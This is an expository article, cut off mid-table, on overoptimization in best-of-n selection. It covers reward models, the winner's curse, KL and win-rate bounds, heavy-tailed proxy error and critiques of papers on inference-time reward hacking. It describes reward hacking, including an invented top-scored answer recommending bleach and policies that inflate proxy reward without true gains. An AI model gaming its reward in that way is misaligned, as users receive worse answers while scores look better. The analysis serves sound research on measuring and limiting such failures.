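# Overoptimization in best-of-n and other inference-time selection

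## How best-of-n selection works and why more samples can hurt

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model, called the reference model, generates n answers to the same prompt, where n is the sample budget. A second system scores each answer, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This takes n times as much computation as generating one answer, but the method is simple and the model can generate the answers in parallel.

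Best-of-n selection picks the answer with the highest score, but the score is only an estimate of quality. A search through many answers can turn up a bad one that scores very well. As n grows, the average score of the selected answers can keep rising while their average quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking.

Take an invented case. Someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the model writes five answers.

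| Draw | Answer | Score | True quality (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blot it, then wash it cold with wool detergent | 1.1 | 7 |
| 2 | The same, with a warning not to rub and the reason why | 1.9 | 9 |
| 3 | Take it to a dry cleaner | 0.3 | 5 |
| 4 | Wash it hot | −0.6 | 1 |
| 5 | A long, neatly numbered plan that ends in chlorine bleach | 2.4 | 0 |

With n = 4 the user gets draw 2, the best answer. With n = 5 the user gets draw 5, which recommends chlorine bleach, and that would dissolve the wool. The score column is the proxy reward, which a program can compute for any answer. The last column is the true reward, the quality the user wants, which is unknown at selection time. One bad draw is weak evidence of overoptimization, which is a claim about averages over many prompts and many sets of draws. On average, the early increases in n usually help.

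### How a reward model learns to score

The score usually comes from a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers typically build it from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with a layer that has a single output. They then train it on people's comparisons of answers, because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a real example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. When a user asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The user preferred the second answer.

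Training turns such pairs into scores by way of the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, an assumption about how preferences arise. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. Only differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to every score would change none of the probabilities, so a score of 2.4 means nothing by itself. This doesn't harm best-of-n, because the winner depends only on the order of the scores within one prompt.

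A comparison label carries very little information, though. The Ramaphosa answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these led to the preference. Over thousands of pairs, the reward model can learn to give points for a feature that only tends to accompany quality.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found errors of this kind in their own reward models. They had collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In one test, they asked people to make small improvements to existing summaries. When the improvement made the summary shorter, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. In another test, they added the sentence "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from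 a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller reward model wrongly scored the padded version higher about two times in three, compared with about one time in four for the larger model.

These reward models were good by the usual measure, agreement with human judges. On news articles, which it had never seen in training, the larger model agreed with the judges 66.5% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. Human judgments are also noisy. The researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of a set of Reddit comparisons. The proxy can differ from the true reward through random error and through systematic bias toward features such as length or a particular closing phrase. Scoring the same answer several times and averaging the scores reduces the random error but not the bias.

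### The winner's curse

In an auction, the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value and so overpays, which economists call the winner's curse. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to best-of-n. The more answers compete, the more likely it is that the winner was chosen because its score was too high.

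Suppose that every answer to a prompt has a true quality of 0, and that the reward model adds to each a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score then averages 1.03 among 4 answers, 1.77 among 16 and 2.51 among 100, although the winner's true quality is always 0.

Now suppose true quality also varies between answers, on a bell curve of the same width. The best of 4 answers has an average score of 1.46 and an average quality of 0.73. The best of 100 has an average score of 3.55 and an average quality of 1.77. Going from 4 to 100 samples more than doubles the overestimate, but the selected answer is still better on average.

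The winner's curse is a reason to trust a high score less as n grows, but it does not by itself make quality fall. Quality falls only if the answers with the very highest scores are worse on average than those scoring just below them, as with the bleach recipe in the table. This can happen when a reward model is usually close but occasionally wrong by an enormous amount, or when it has a systematic weakness that only a few answers trigger.

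### Where the winners come from

The scale of the scores is arbitrary, so theorists usually replace a score with its score quantile u, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. An answer at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of the model's answers. The u of a single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The winner of n independent draws falls below quantile u only if all n draws do, which, ignoring ties, has probability u^n. Differentiating this gives the density of the winner's quantile, n·u^(n−1). The density is flat for n = 1, but for n = 64 it is close to zero over most of the range and climbs to 64 at u = 1.

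| Sample budget n | Median quantile of the winner | Share of winners from the top 1% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.841 | 4% |
| 16 | 0.958 | 15% |
| 64 | 0.989 | 47% |
| 256 | 0.997 | 92% |

At n = 64, about half of the answers users see come from the top 1% of scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Whether or Where?* that a fault confined to that top 1% can determine how the whole system performs while barely changing the averages developers use to grade reward models.

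Suppose that 1 answer in 100 has a defect that makes the reward model score it above all others, and that the model orders the remaining pairs correctly 75% of the time. About 2 in 100 random test pairs include a defective answer, so the measured accuracy is about 73.5%. A developer could easily overlook that loss of 1.5 points or blame it on a slightly small data set, since Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.1 points just by doubling their training data. Yet best-of-n selects a defective answer 4% of the time at n = 4 and 47% of the time at n = 64.

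Average ranking accuracy still has some value. Gui and colleagues tested real pools of answers whose correctness a program could check and found few declines as n grew, all of them in code generation. Their statistic, which uses only the top of the ranking, and ordinary ranking accuracy were about equally good at predicting where a cap on n would help. Reward models that rank well overall often seem to rank well at the top too. But the arithmetic shows that this isn't guaranteed, so a developer who plans to use n = 64 has a reason to check.

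### Origins and present use

Researchers working on human feedback first used best-of-n partly as a way to test metrics. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to know how far they could optimize an automatic metric before it stopped being useful, and selecting the best of up to 2,048 summaries was a simple way to find out. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level for summaries selected by ROUGE than for those selected by the reward models.

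In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with citations. They then drew 4, 16 or 64 answers per question and returned the one their reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained with reinforcement learning to raise the same reward, people preferred its answers to that baseline only 58% of the time. The team suggested several explanations. One was that most of the reward model's training data came from the unoptimized model and from best-of-n, which may have made it more robust to overoptimization by selection than by reinforcement learning. They also found that, for a fixed amount of computing, some selection usually helped, but running a larger model was better than doing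 a lot of selection.

Developers now use the method mostly for code, and they usually filter the samples before scoring them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* announcement in September 2025 reported that the model solved 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, in single attempts. It solved 82.0% when Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the tests visible in the code, and had an internal scoring model choose among the rest. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts, and its "high compute" setup added some other complexity, so the 4.8-point gain does not cleanly measure the scorer's contribution.

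*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes OpenAI's o1-ioi system, which generated 10,000 candidate programs for each problem in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The system could submit only 50 programs per problem, and it chose them using a learned scoring function and the results of public tests and tests the model had written itself. It scored 213 points, while 50 random submissions would have averaged 156. When OpenAI lifted the limit and submitted all 10,000, the score was 362, just above the gold-medal line. Selection clearly helped, but it missed many correct programs in the pool. On these problems, a better reference model helped more than an elaborate selector. OpenAI's later o3 model scored 396 points with 50 submissions chosen from 1,024 samples by a much simpler rule, which picked the programs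 on which the model had spent the most computation.

Research on coding agents has since replaced real tests with simulated ones. In *SWE-Master* (2026), an agent makes several attempts at a software repair, and a model from the companion project *SWE-World* (2026) predicts the test report for each. The model makes three predictions per attempt to reduce noise, and the system selects the attempt with the best average. The success rate rose consistently with the number of attempts but remained below that of perfect selection, which would find a correct repair whenever the pool contained one. The gap between the two rates is the success lost by selecting with a proxy.

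Rising curves like this one do not show what happens at a larger n or with a weaker scorer. Derivations can show which kinds of scorer error must eventually make quality fall, and experiments with a simulated ground truth can test those derivations at budgets where human judgment would cost too much. Both depend on assumptions about the ground truth. Mathematics and code avoid those assumptions when a program can check the answers, but qualities that no program can check need human judges. Experiments on images, video and robot actions test whether the effect depends on text.

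## How much best-of-n gains for how far it moves the model

Developers test a reference model for many things besides the quality a reward model scores, such as accuracy, tone and refusal of dangerous requests. Selection changes which answers users see, and the bigger the change, the less those test results apply to the final system. Theorists therefore judge a selection method by its win rate against the reference model and by how far it moves from that model, measured in KL divergence. In this section, the answer with the higher proxy reward wins.

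Best-of-n can only return an answer that it drew, which limits how far it can move the model. If the reference model gives an answer with probability p, the chance that at least one of n draws is that answer is at most n·p. So best-of-n can't make any answer, or any category of answers, more than n times as likely as before. If the reference model produces dangerous instructions once in 10,000 answers, best-of-64 produces them at most 64 times in 10,000, however bad the reward model is. The limit is much less reassuring for common faults. If 1% of the reference model's answers have a fault, the limit is 64%, and the true worst case is the 47% found earlier.

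KL divergence turns this kind of ratio into one average. If p(y) is the probability of answer y under the reference model and q(y) its probability after selection, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log(q(y) / p(y)).

The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made an answer, averaged over many answers from the selecting system. It is 0 if selection changes nothing, and 0.69 nats if every answer the system returns has become twice as likely. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times likelier, so its KL divergence never exceeds log n.

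The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is less than log n, because only answers at the very top of the ranking become n times as likely. An answer at score quantile u becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely, so the KL divergence is the average of log n + (n−1)·log u over the selected answers. The average of log u over those answers is −1/n, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n.

Stiennon and colleagues, among others, had treated this formula as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound for a model with a finite set of possible answers. They also proved that the win rate is at most n/(n+1). Suppose we draw n+1 answers, give n of them to best-of-n and keep one as the fresh answer. Without ties, the fresh answer is the best of the whole set with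 probability 1/(n+1), so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1).

| Sample budget n | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.999 |

Most of the gain in win rate comes at small n. Going from 64 to 1,024 samples takes 16 times the computation and nearly doubles the distance from the reference model, but raises the win rate by only about 1.4 percentage points.

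A win rate ignores margins, so the average score needs a different bound. Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that no method can raise the average score by more than σ·√(2·KL) if the reference model's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For best-of-n, this allows a gain of 1.13 standard deviations at n = 4 and 1.92 at n = 16. With normally distributed scores, the actual gains are 1.03 and 1.77, as in the winner's curse example, so best-of-n gets close to the limit. Doubling the limit takes four times the KL divergence, whatever the algorithm, unless the reference model's scores have heavier tails.

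### When the formula overstates the distance

Beirami and colleagues give a toy example in which the formula greatly overestimates the KL divergence. A model has two equally likely outputs, and the reward model prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws are the worse one, which has probability 1/2^n. The better output's probability starts at 50% and can at most double, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. At n = 4, the true value is 0.46 and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 64, the true value is practically 0.69 and the formula gives 3.17.

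The win rate also levels off early. Once best-of-n almost always returns the better output, a fresh draw from the base model gives the same output half the time. These ties count as half a win, so the win rate approaches 0.75 rather than 1.

Ties between different answers have the same effect. Suppose the reward is a test that a program either passes or fails, and 1 program in 10 passes. With ties broken at random, selection can at most move all the probability onto passing programs, without changing their relative odds. The KL divergence therefore stays below log 10 = 2.30 nats and the win rate below 0.95. Papers also count ties differently. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) counts a tie as a win, and under that rule the win rate in both of these examples approaches 1. This makes win rates from different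 papers hard to compare if their reward models often give equal scores.

The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice. If the reference model gives no answer a probability above δ, and no two answers have the same score, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. At n = 64, the error is sure to be below 0.01 nats if the most likely answer has a probability under about 1 in 800,000. A reply of several paragraphs easily meets this condition, but the answer to "What is the capital of France?" does not. When Beirami and colleagues tested prompts like that one on Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, the formula was already quite inaccurate at around 20 samples. Repeated answers affect the win-rate bound less, with an error of at most (n−1)δ/2.

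A more worrying case for overoptimization is a model with five possible answers, where the highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. As n grows, the KL divergence first levels off near log 4 (1.39 nats), because best-of-n almost always picks the second-best answer. When n approaches 10,000, the rare answer starts to appear and the divergence climbs toward log 10,000 (9.21 nats). A developer who looked only at n up to 100 would think selection had finished changing the model.

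The formula is an upper bound on KL divergence, so best-of-n's actual trade-off between win rate and KL divergence is at least as good as the one in published curves that used the formula.

### The best possible trade

How good is that trade-off compared with the best any method could do? The score quantile makes this easy to answer. Let f(u) be the density of the selected answer's quantile. For the reference model f is 1 everywhere. The win rate W is the average of u under f, and the KL divergence is the average of log f(u). Suppose each nat of KL divergence has a price β, measured in win rate. The aim is then to make W − β·KL as large as possible, and a little algebra gives

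W − β·KL(f) = β·log Z − β·KL(f‖g), where g(u) = e^(u/β) / Z

and Z is the constant that makes g a proper density. The first term on the right doesn't depend on f. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when f equals g. So g is the best choice. Writing c for 1/β,

g(u) = c·e^(cu) / (e^c − 1).

The exponentially tilted distribution, or the tilt, multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's quantile, at a rate set by c. Its win rate is W = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c and its KL divergence is c·W − log((e^c − 1)/c).

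Best-of-4 has a win rate of 0.80 and a KL divergence of 0.636 nats. The tilt, which is the ideal method, reaches the same win rate at a strength of about 4.8, with a KL divergence of about 0.617 nats, or 0.019 nats less. At the same KL divergence as best-of-4, the tilt's win rate is about 0.804.

The table also includes a third method, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. The system keeps drawing answers until one scores above a threshold. If 40% of answers score above the threshold, the win rate is again 0.80.

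| Method, at a win rate of 0.80 | KL divergence (nats) | Share of answers from the top 1% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt, strength 4.8 | 0.617 | 4.7% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.636 | 3.9% |
| Redraw until an answer is in the top 40% | 0.916 | 2.5% |

Rewind-and-repeat moves the model much further than best-of-n for the same win rate. But it takes less compute because it needs 2.5 draws on average, and Beirami and colleagues recommend it over best-of-n for raising the reward with a fixed amount of compute.

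Nobody can sample directly from the tilt with a real language model. To choose the next token, the short piece of text that a model generates at each step, the system would need the scores of every possible continuation, and their number grows exponentially with length. Best-of-n needs only samples and scores, which is why its closeness to the tilt matters in practice. (Khalaf and colleagues get closer still with Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers each time and stays within about 0.007 nats of the tilt.)

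### How far the near-optimality results reach

The BoNBoN paper, by Gui and colleagues, shows that for every n, the tilt beats best-of-n by less than one percentage point of win rate at equal KL divergence. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-2 wins 66.7% of the time and the tilt about 67.6%, and it shrinks as n grows. The proof assumes that no two answers have the same score and that answers form a continuum, so no single answer has a noticeable probability. Real models do give single answers noticeable probability, but the paper also shows that the resulting error goes to zero as the probability of the most likely answer does. The continuum assumption seems harmless for long replies, but it isn't for short factual answers, for the reasons in the toy example.

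The result also depends on measuring success by win rate. Gui and colleagues argue that this is natural when a reward model has learned only from comparisons, since comparisons determine the order of answers much better than the distances between them. When scores have an absolute meaning, the size of a win matters, so the average score is a better target. The same derivation then gives a tilt in the raw score r, with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the standard way to train a model on human feedback, targets this distribution.

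Best-of-n can also come close to tilting by the score, depending on how the scores are distributed. Its density n·u^(n−1) is a tilt by the logarithm of the quantile u, because u^(n−1) = e^((n−1)·log u). The two methods agree exactly when the scores rise in proportion to log u. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that this is the only case of exact agreement for single-step outputs with distinct scores. It requires scores that have a hard maximum and thin out exponentially below it. Few reward models are likely to produce that distribution, so the match is generally approximate.

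Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that the two methods nevertheless converge for very long answers. They assume that the model draws each of the m tokens in an answer independently from one fixed distribution, and that the score is a sum of points for individual tokens. They set the sample budget to n = e^(mδ), which allows a KL divergence of δ nats per token. That many draws can be expected to include any mix of tokens whose KL divergence from the usual mix is at most δ per token. The best-scoring of those mixes is the one the tilt would produce, so best-of-n earns the same reward per token as the optimum. They also show that any method within the same KL budget that earns nearly the optimal reward must itself be close to the optimal distribution.

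These assumptions are far from realistic for language models. Each token depends on the ones before it, and the correctness of a proof is not a sum of per-token scores. The sample budget, e^(mδ), is also a problem, because it is about 485 million at δ = 0.1 and 200 tokens. Finally, the theorem concerns the gap per token, so the total gap may keep growing with length, as long as it grows more slowly than length.

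Balasundaram and Rameshwar showed that the same convergence holds without one of the assumptions. In their version, each token may depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, and the reward is the sum of scores for neighbouring stretches of text. Such a reward can cover goals like avoiding repetition, but still not a judgment of the answer as a whole. The sample budget also grows just as fast as before.

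There is less evidence at ordinary budgets. Mroueh derived a bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n and the score tilt that holds at finite n, for scores between −M and M. The bound contains a term that grows exponentially with M times the strength of the tilt. For scores spread evenly between −1 and 1 and n = 64, the bound exceeds 10^70 nats, which is too large to be useful. In numerical checks on random models and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outputs, Yang and colleagues found a gap of at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, the gap stayed below 0.5. But random rewards probably lack the systematic faults of a learned reward model.

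### What near-optimality leaves out

Every result above takes the reward model's ranking as given. In the red wine example, the top-ranked answer was the one with bleach, and a method that is optimal for that ranking is very good at finding such answers. The derivation of the tilt therefore doesn't rule out overoptimization. Mroueh extends the √KL ceiling to the true reward, where the possible gain shrinks by the amount the proxy overestimates. Whether best-of-n stays near-optimal when wins are measured by the true reward is a separate and disputed question.

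At a win rate of 0.80, methods with lower KL divergence take more of their answers from the top 1% of scores, as the last column of the comparison table shows. The very highest-scoring answers become 4.8 times as likely with the tilt, 4 times with best-of-4, and 2.5 times with rewind-and-repeat. This could be a further problem, because if the reward model's worst mistakes are in that top 1%, the method with the best trade-off returns them most often.

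A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either, because it is an average. Suppose some method raises the rate of a dangerous kind of answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is only 0.036 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. For rare harms the factor-n limit is the better protection, since best-of-4 could raise that rate to at most 4 in 10,000. Still, 0.64 nats is a noticeable change for users. At n = 4, the share of answers they see from the top 37% by score rises from 37% to 84%.

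KL divergence can also miss changes that readers notice at once. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on preference data with several methods and compared versions that won about equally often. Some gave answers nearly twice as long on average as before fine-tuning, but the estimated KL divergence barely reflected this. Best-of-n selection changed answer length very little in the same tests. However, the reward model used for selection also judged quality, so the experiment could not have revealed overoptimization.

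## What order statistics say about when true quality falls

The win rates and KL divergences in the previous section come from the reward model's own ranking, so they don't measure whether the top-ranked answers are good. To measure that, we need the calibration curve Q(u), the average true reward of the answers at score quantile u. Q never falls as u rises if the reward model is perfect, but it drops near u = 1 if the model gives its highest scores to bad answers, such as ones recommending bleach. An order statistic is a value chosen by its place in a sorted sample, such as the largest of n draws. We can use order statistics to calculate the average true reward of best-of-n from Q for every n.

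### The quantile identity

Recall that the winner's score quantile has density n·u^(n−1). The average true reward of the winner is therefore the average of Q under that density:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

Khalaf and colleagues used this identity in 2025, and Gui and colleagues built on it in *Whether or Where?*. The identity assumes that no two answers have the same score. It depends on the reward model only through Q, so two reward models with the same calibration curve give the same true reward at every n, even if their scores are very different.

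A similar formula works for a finite pool. If a developer draws n answers at random from a pool of K, the answer with the j-th lowest score is selected with probability C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the five red wine answers, the average true quality of the selected answer over all possible draws is 4.4 at n = 1, 4.6 at n = 2, 3.4 at n = 3, 1.8 at n = 4 and 0 at n = 5. A developer can compute this average for every n up to K after scoring and grading a single pool.

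Suppose a reward model ranks perfectly except in the top 5% of scores, so that Q(u) = u up to 0.95 and 0 above it. The integral gives V(n) = n/(n+1) · 0.95^(n+1).

| Sample budget n | Average score quantile of the winner | Average true reward V(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.451 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.572 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.619 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.560 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.394 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.035 |

As n grows, the proxy keeps rising, but the true reward peaks at n = 4. From n = 14 on, best-of-n is worse than returning a single random answer. If every answer has exactly the average true reward of its quantile, this reward model still orders about 90% of random pairs correctly.

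The peak comes at 4 because the fourth draw raises Q on average and the fifth lowers it. An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the current winner. After n draws, the chance that one more moves the winner from below a given quantile u to above it is u^n·(1−u), because the first n draws must all be below u and the new one above it. Weighting the changes in Q by these probabilities and adding them up gives the expected effect of the extra draw. The fourth draw gains 0.049 from the rising part of Q and loses 0.041 at the drop. The fifth gains 0.032 and loses 0.039.

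The weight u^n·(1−u) is largest at u = n/(n+1). The effect of an extra draw therefore depends mostly on Q around the 80th percentile at n = 4, and around the 99th at n = 99.

### Four regimes, and a claim that goes too far

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the true reward can change as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (which they call reward hacking), or fall and then rise (reward grokking).

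In reward grokking, the least intuitive of these patterns, true quality falls and then rises as n grows. Suppose the lowest-scoring 50% of answers are clumsily written and half of them are correct. The next 40% are polished and wrong, and the top 10% are polished and right. A single answer is correct 35% of the time. With two samples this drops to 31.5%, because polished wrong answers outscore clumsy right ones. It recovers to 37.5% at n = 4 and reaches 81% at n = 16, when the winner usually comes from the top 10%. A developer who compared only one sample with two would wrongly conclude that selection was harmful.

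The first version of the paper, from June 2025, claims that these four regimes are the only possibilities. Its main theorem states that for any bounded true reward, V(n) either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. This is too strong, as an example can show. Let Q be 0 up to the 50th percentile, 1 up to the 90th, 0.2 up to the 99.9th and 0.8 above that. Then

V(n) = 0.8 + 0.8·0.9^n − 0.5^n − 0.6·0.999^n.

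| Sample budget n | Average true reward V(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 |
| 4 | 0.665 |
| 47 | 0.233 |
| 1,000 | 0.579 |
| 1,500 | 0.666 |

The true reward rises, falls and rises again, returning to its early peak only at about 1,500 samples.

Khalaf and colleagues' proof misapplies a theorem by Samuel Karlin, which limits how often an average can change sign when the weights shift steadily toward higher values. The theorem applies to the average of one fixed function, but the function they average, the true reward multiplied by the rate at which its weight changes, is different for each n.

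They also distinguish the four regimes by whether Q slopes up or down at the very bottom and very top of the ranking. Q in the example could slope slightly upward at both ends, and their rule would then predict steady improvement, although V(n) loses almost two-thirds of its value between n = 4 and n = 47. The mistake also affects their tuning method, HedgeTune, which searches for a point where V(n) stops changing and could return the low point at 47 as easily as the peak at 4.

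Gui and colleagues proved that V(n) never has more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, more samples never lower V(n). If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) has at most one peak. In the example, both curves have two turning points, so V(n) has as many as the theorem allows.

The single-peak case shows why this works. Each extra draw gains some quality on the rising part of Q and loses some on the falling part. As n grows, the winner moves up the ranking, so the losses grow relative to the gains. In the example with the defective top 5%, the ratio of gain to loss was 1.2 for the fourth draw and 0.83 for the fifth, and it keeps shrinking. So once an extra draw stops helping, no later one can help. The general proof extends this argument to any number of turns.

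Best-of-n can also smooth out a turn in Q. If Q(u) = u except for a dip to 0 between the 90th and 91st percentiles, V(n) still rises at every n, because no value of n concentrates the winners in such a narrow band. Averaging over prompts, however, can add turns. If easy questions peak at a small n and hard ones at a large n, the average can rise and fall more than once.

Khalaf and colleagues call their theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it does not imply that true quality must eventually fall, since steady improvement is one of their four regimes. As n grows, V(n) must approach the value of Q at the very top of the ranking. If that value is lower than the true reward at some smaller budget, taking more samples must eventually lose some of the gain. Whether it is lower depends on the reward model, reference model and task.

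### Which errors bend the curve down

To explain why Q would turn down at the top, we can start with the simplest model of a reward model, in which the score is the true reward plus an independent random error. Suppose half the answers are correct, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. An answer that scores 10 is either correct with an error of 9 or wrong with an error of 10. The chance that it is correct depends on how much more common an error of 9 is than an error of 10.

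The table gives that chance for three kinds of error. The Gaussian errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace errors become less common by a factor of e ≈ 2.72 with each additional point of error. The Student-t errors have 3 degrees of freedom and heavy tails, which means that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

| Score of the answer | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
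|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Raising n produces higher winning scores, which moves best-of-n down the table. With Gaussian errors, the winner becomes ever more likely to be correct. With Laplace errors, its chance of being correct levels off at 73%. With Student-t errors, that chance falls back to the 50% of a random answer, because an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99, so an extreme score gives almost no evidence that the answer is correct.

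Gui and colleagues proved the same pattern for any bounded true reward with independent errors. They also showed that more samples never lower Q, whatever the mix of good and bad answers, if each additional point of error reduces the error's probability by at least as large a factor as the previous point did. Gaussian and Laplace errors meet this condition. If the errors don't meet it, there is always some right-or-wrong task on which Q falls at some point as samples are added.

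Even in the Gaussian case, true reward improves slowly as n grows. If the true reward is spread evenly over a range, the shortfall from the best possible reward eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log n). Halving the shortfall then means raising n to the fourth power, so a developer already in this regime at n = 64 would need about 17 million samples.

When errors have heavy tails, the best number of samples is often small. For right-or-wrong answers with an average success rate of 50%, Gui and colleagues calculated an optimum of 5 samples for Student-t errors with 1 degree of freedom, 11 for 3 degrees and 22 to 24 for 5 degrees. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. Tripling the size of the errors made very little difference to these optima and mainly lowered the peak.

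The decline after the peak can be very gradual. With ν degrees of freedom, the remaining advantage over a random answer eventually shrinks like n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, that factor is about 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom but still 0.81 for 30. With 30 degrees of freedom, a test that stops at 512 samples could easily show no decline, even though the gain must eventually disappear.

### Errors that are larger for bad answers

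The assumption that errors don't depend on quality is doubtful. Answers can be wrong in many ways that were rare in the reward model's training data, so scores for wrong answers may well be more erratic. Gui and colleagues showed that the reassuring Gaussian result can then fail. If the errors are Gaussian but their standard deviation varies with the true reward, the selected answer's true reward approaches the level with the largest standard deviation as n grows. If that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than random selection.

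The width of a normal distribution matters more than its center for how often extreme values occur. For example, scores for correct answers might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while scores for wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 is then 9 standard deviations above the mean for a correct answer but only 5 for a wrong one, so almost every answer that scores 10 is wrong.

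True quality can fall when errors grow in proportion to the size of the true reward. Suppose true rewards run from −2 to 1 and the score is the true reward multiplied by a random factor centered on 1. Answers at −2 have the widest range of scores, and a negative factor can make those scores high. With enough samples, best-of-n returns the worst answers the reference model can produce.

### Heavy tails under a KL limit

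*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how heavy-tailed reward error affects reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the error has light tails, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true reward. If it has heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the reference model.

A policy can greatly raise its average proxy score while staying close to the reference model and barely changing true quality. Suppose that for large t, a share 1/t³ of the reference model's answers have a proxy score above t, so 1 answer in 10^18 scores above a million. A policy that returns such an answer once in 1,000 replies, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises the average score by about 1,000 points. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 0.04 nats, so a penalty on KL divergence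 would have little effect on it. The average true quality barely changes because the other 999 replies in 1,000 are the same as before.

Best-of-n can't make that jump because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. Returning such an answer once in 1,000 replies would take about 10^15 draws. With heavy-tailed errors, best-of-n instead loses its gains gradually, as in the Student-t example.

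Kwa and colleagues adapted a discrete optimization method to measure the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that heavy tails are common in many real-world settings and could appear in future sources of reward. In best-of-n, light tails make it less likely that the selected answer's quality falls back to the average, but quality can still fall below the average if the error varies more for wrong answers.

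### Correct and incorrect answers in competition

When every answer is either right or wrong, best-of-n succeeds exactly when the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest score among the incorrect ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes selection this way. If each answer is correct with probability p, a large sample contains about n·p correct and n·(1−p) incorrect answers, so success depends on which group's maximum grows faster as n increases.

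Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of incorrect answers one with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The maximum of many draws from a normal distribution is roughly its mean plus √(2·log n) standard deviations. (The shares p and 1−p matter less, so this approximation leaves them out.) If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect answers have the wider spread, the correct group leads at first and the incorrect group eventually overtakes it. Setting the two maxima equal gives

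μc + σc·√(2·log n) = μw + σw·√(2·log n),

and solving for n gives the crossover scale

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.4, the exponent is 1/0.32 = 3.125, and n* is about 23. Because of the exponential, small changes in either gap change n* a lot.

| Spread gap σw − σc, for a mean gap of 1 | Crossover scale n* |
|---|---|
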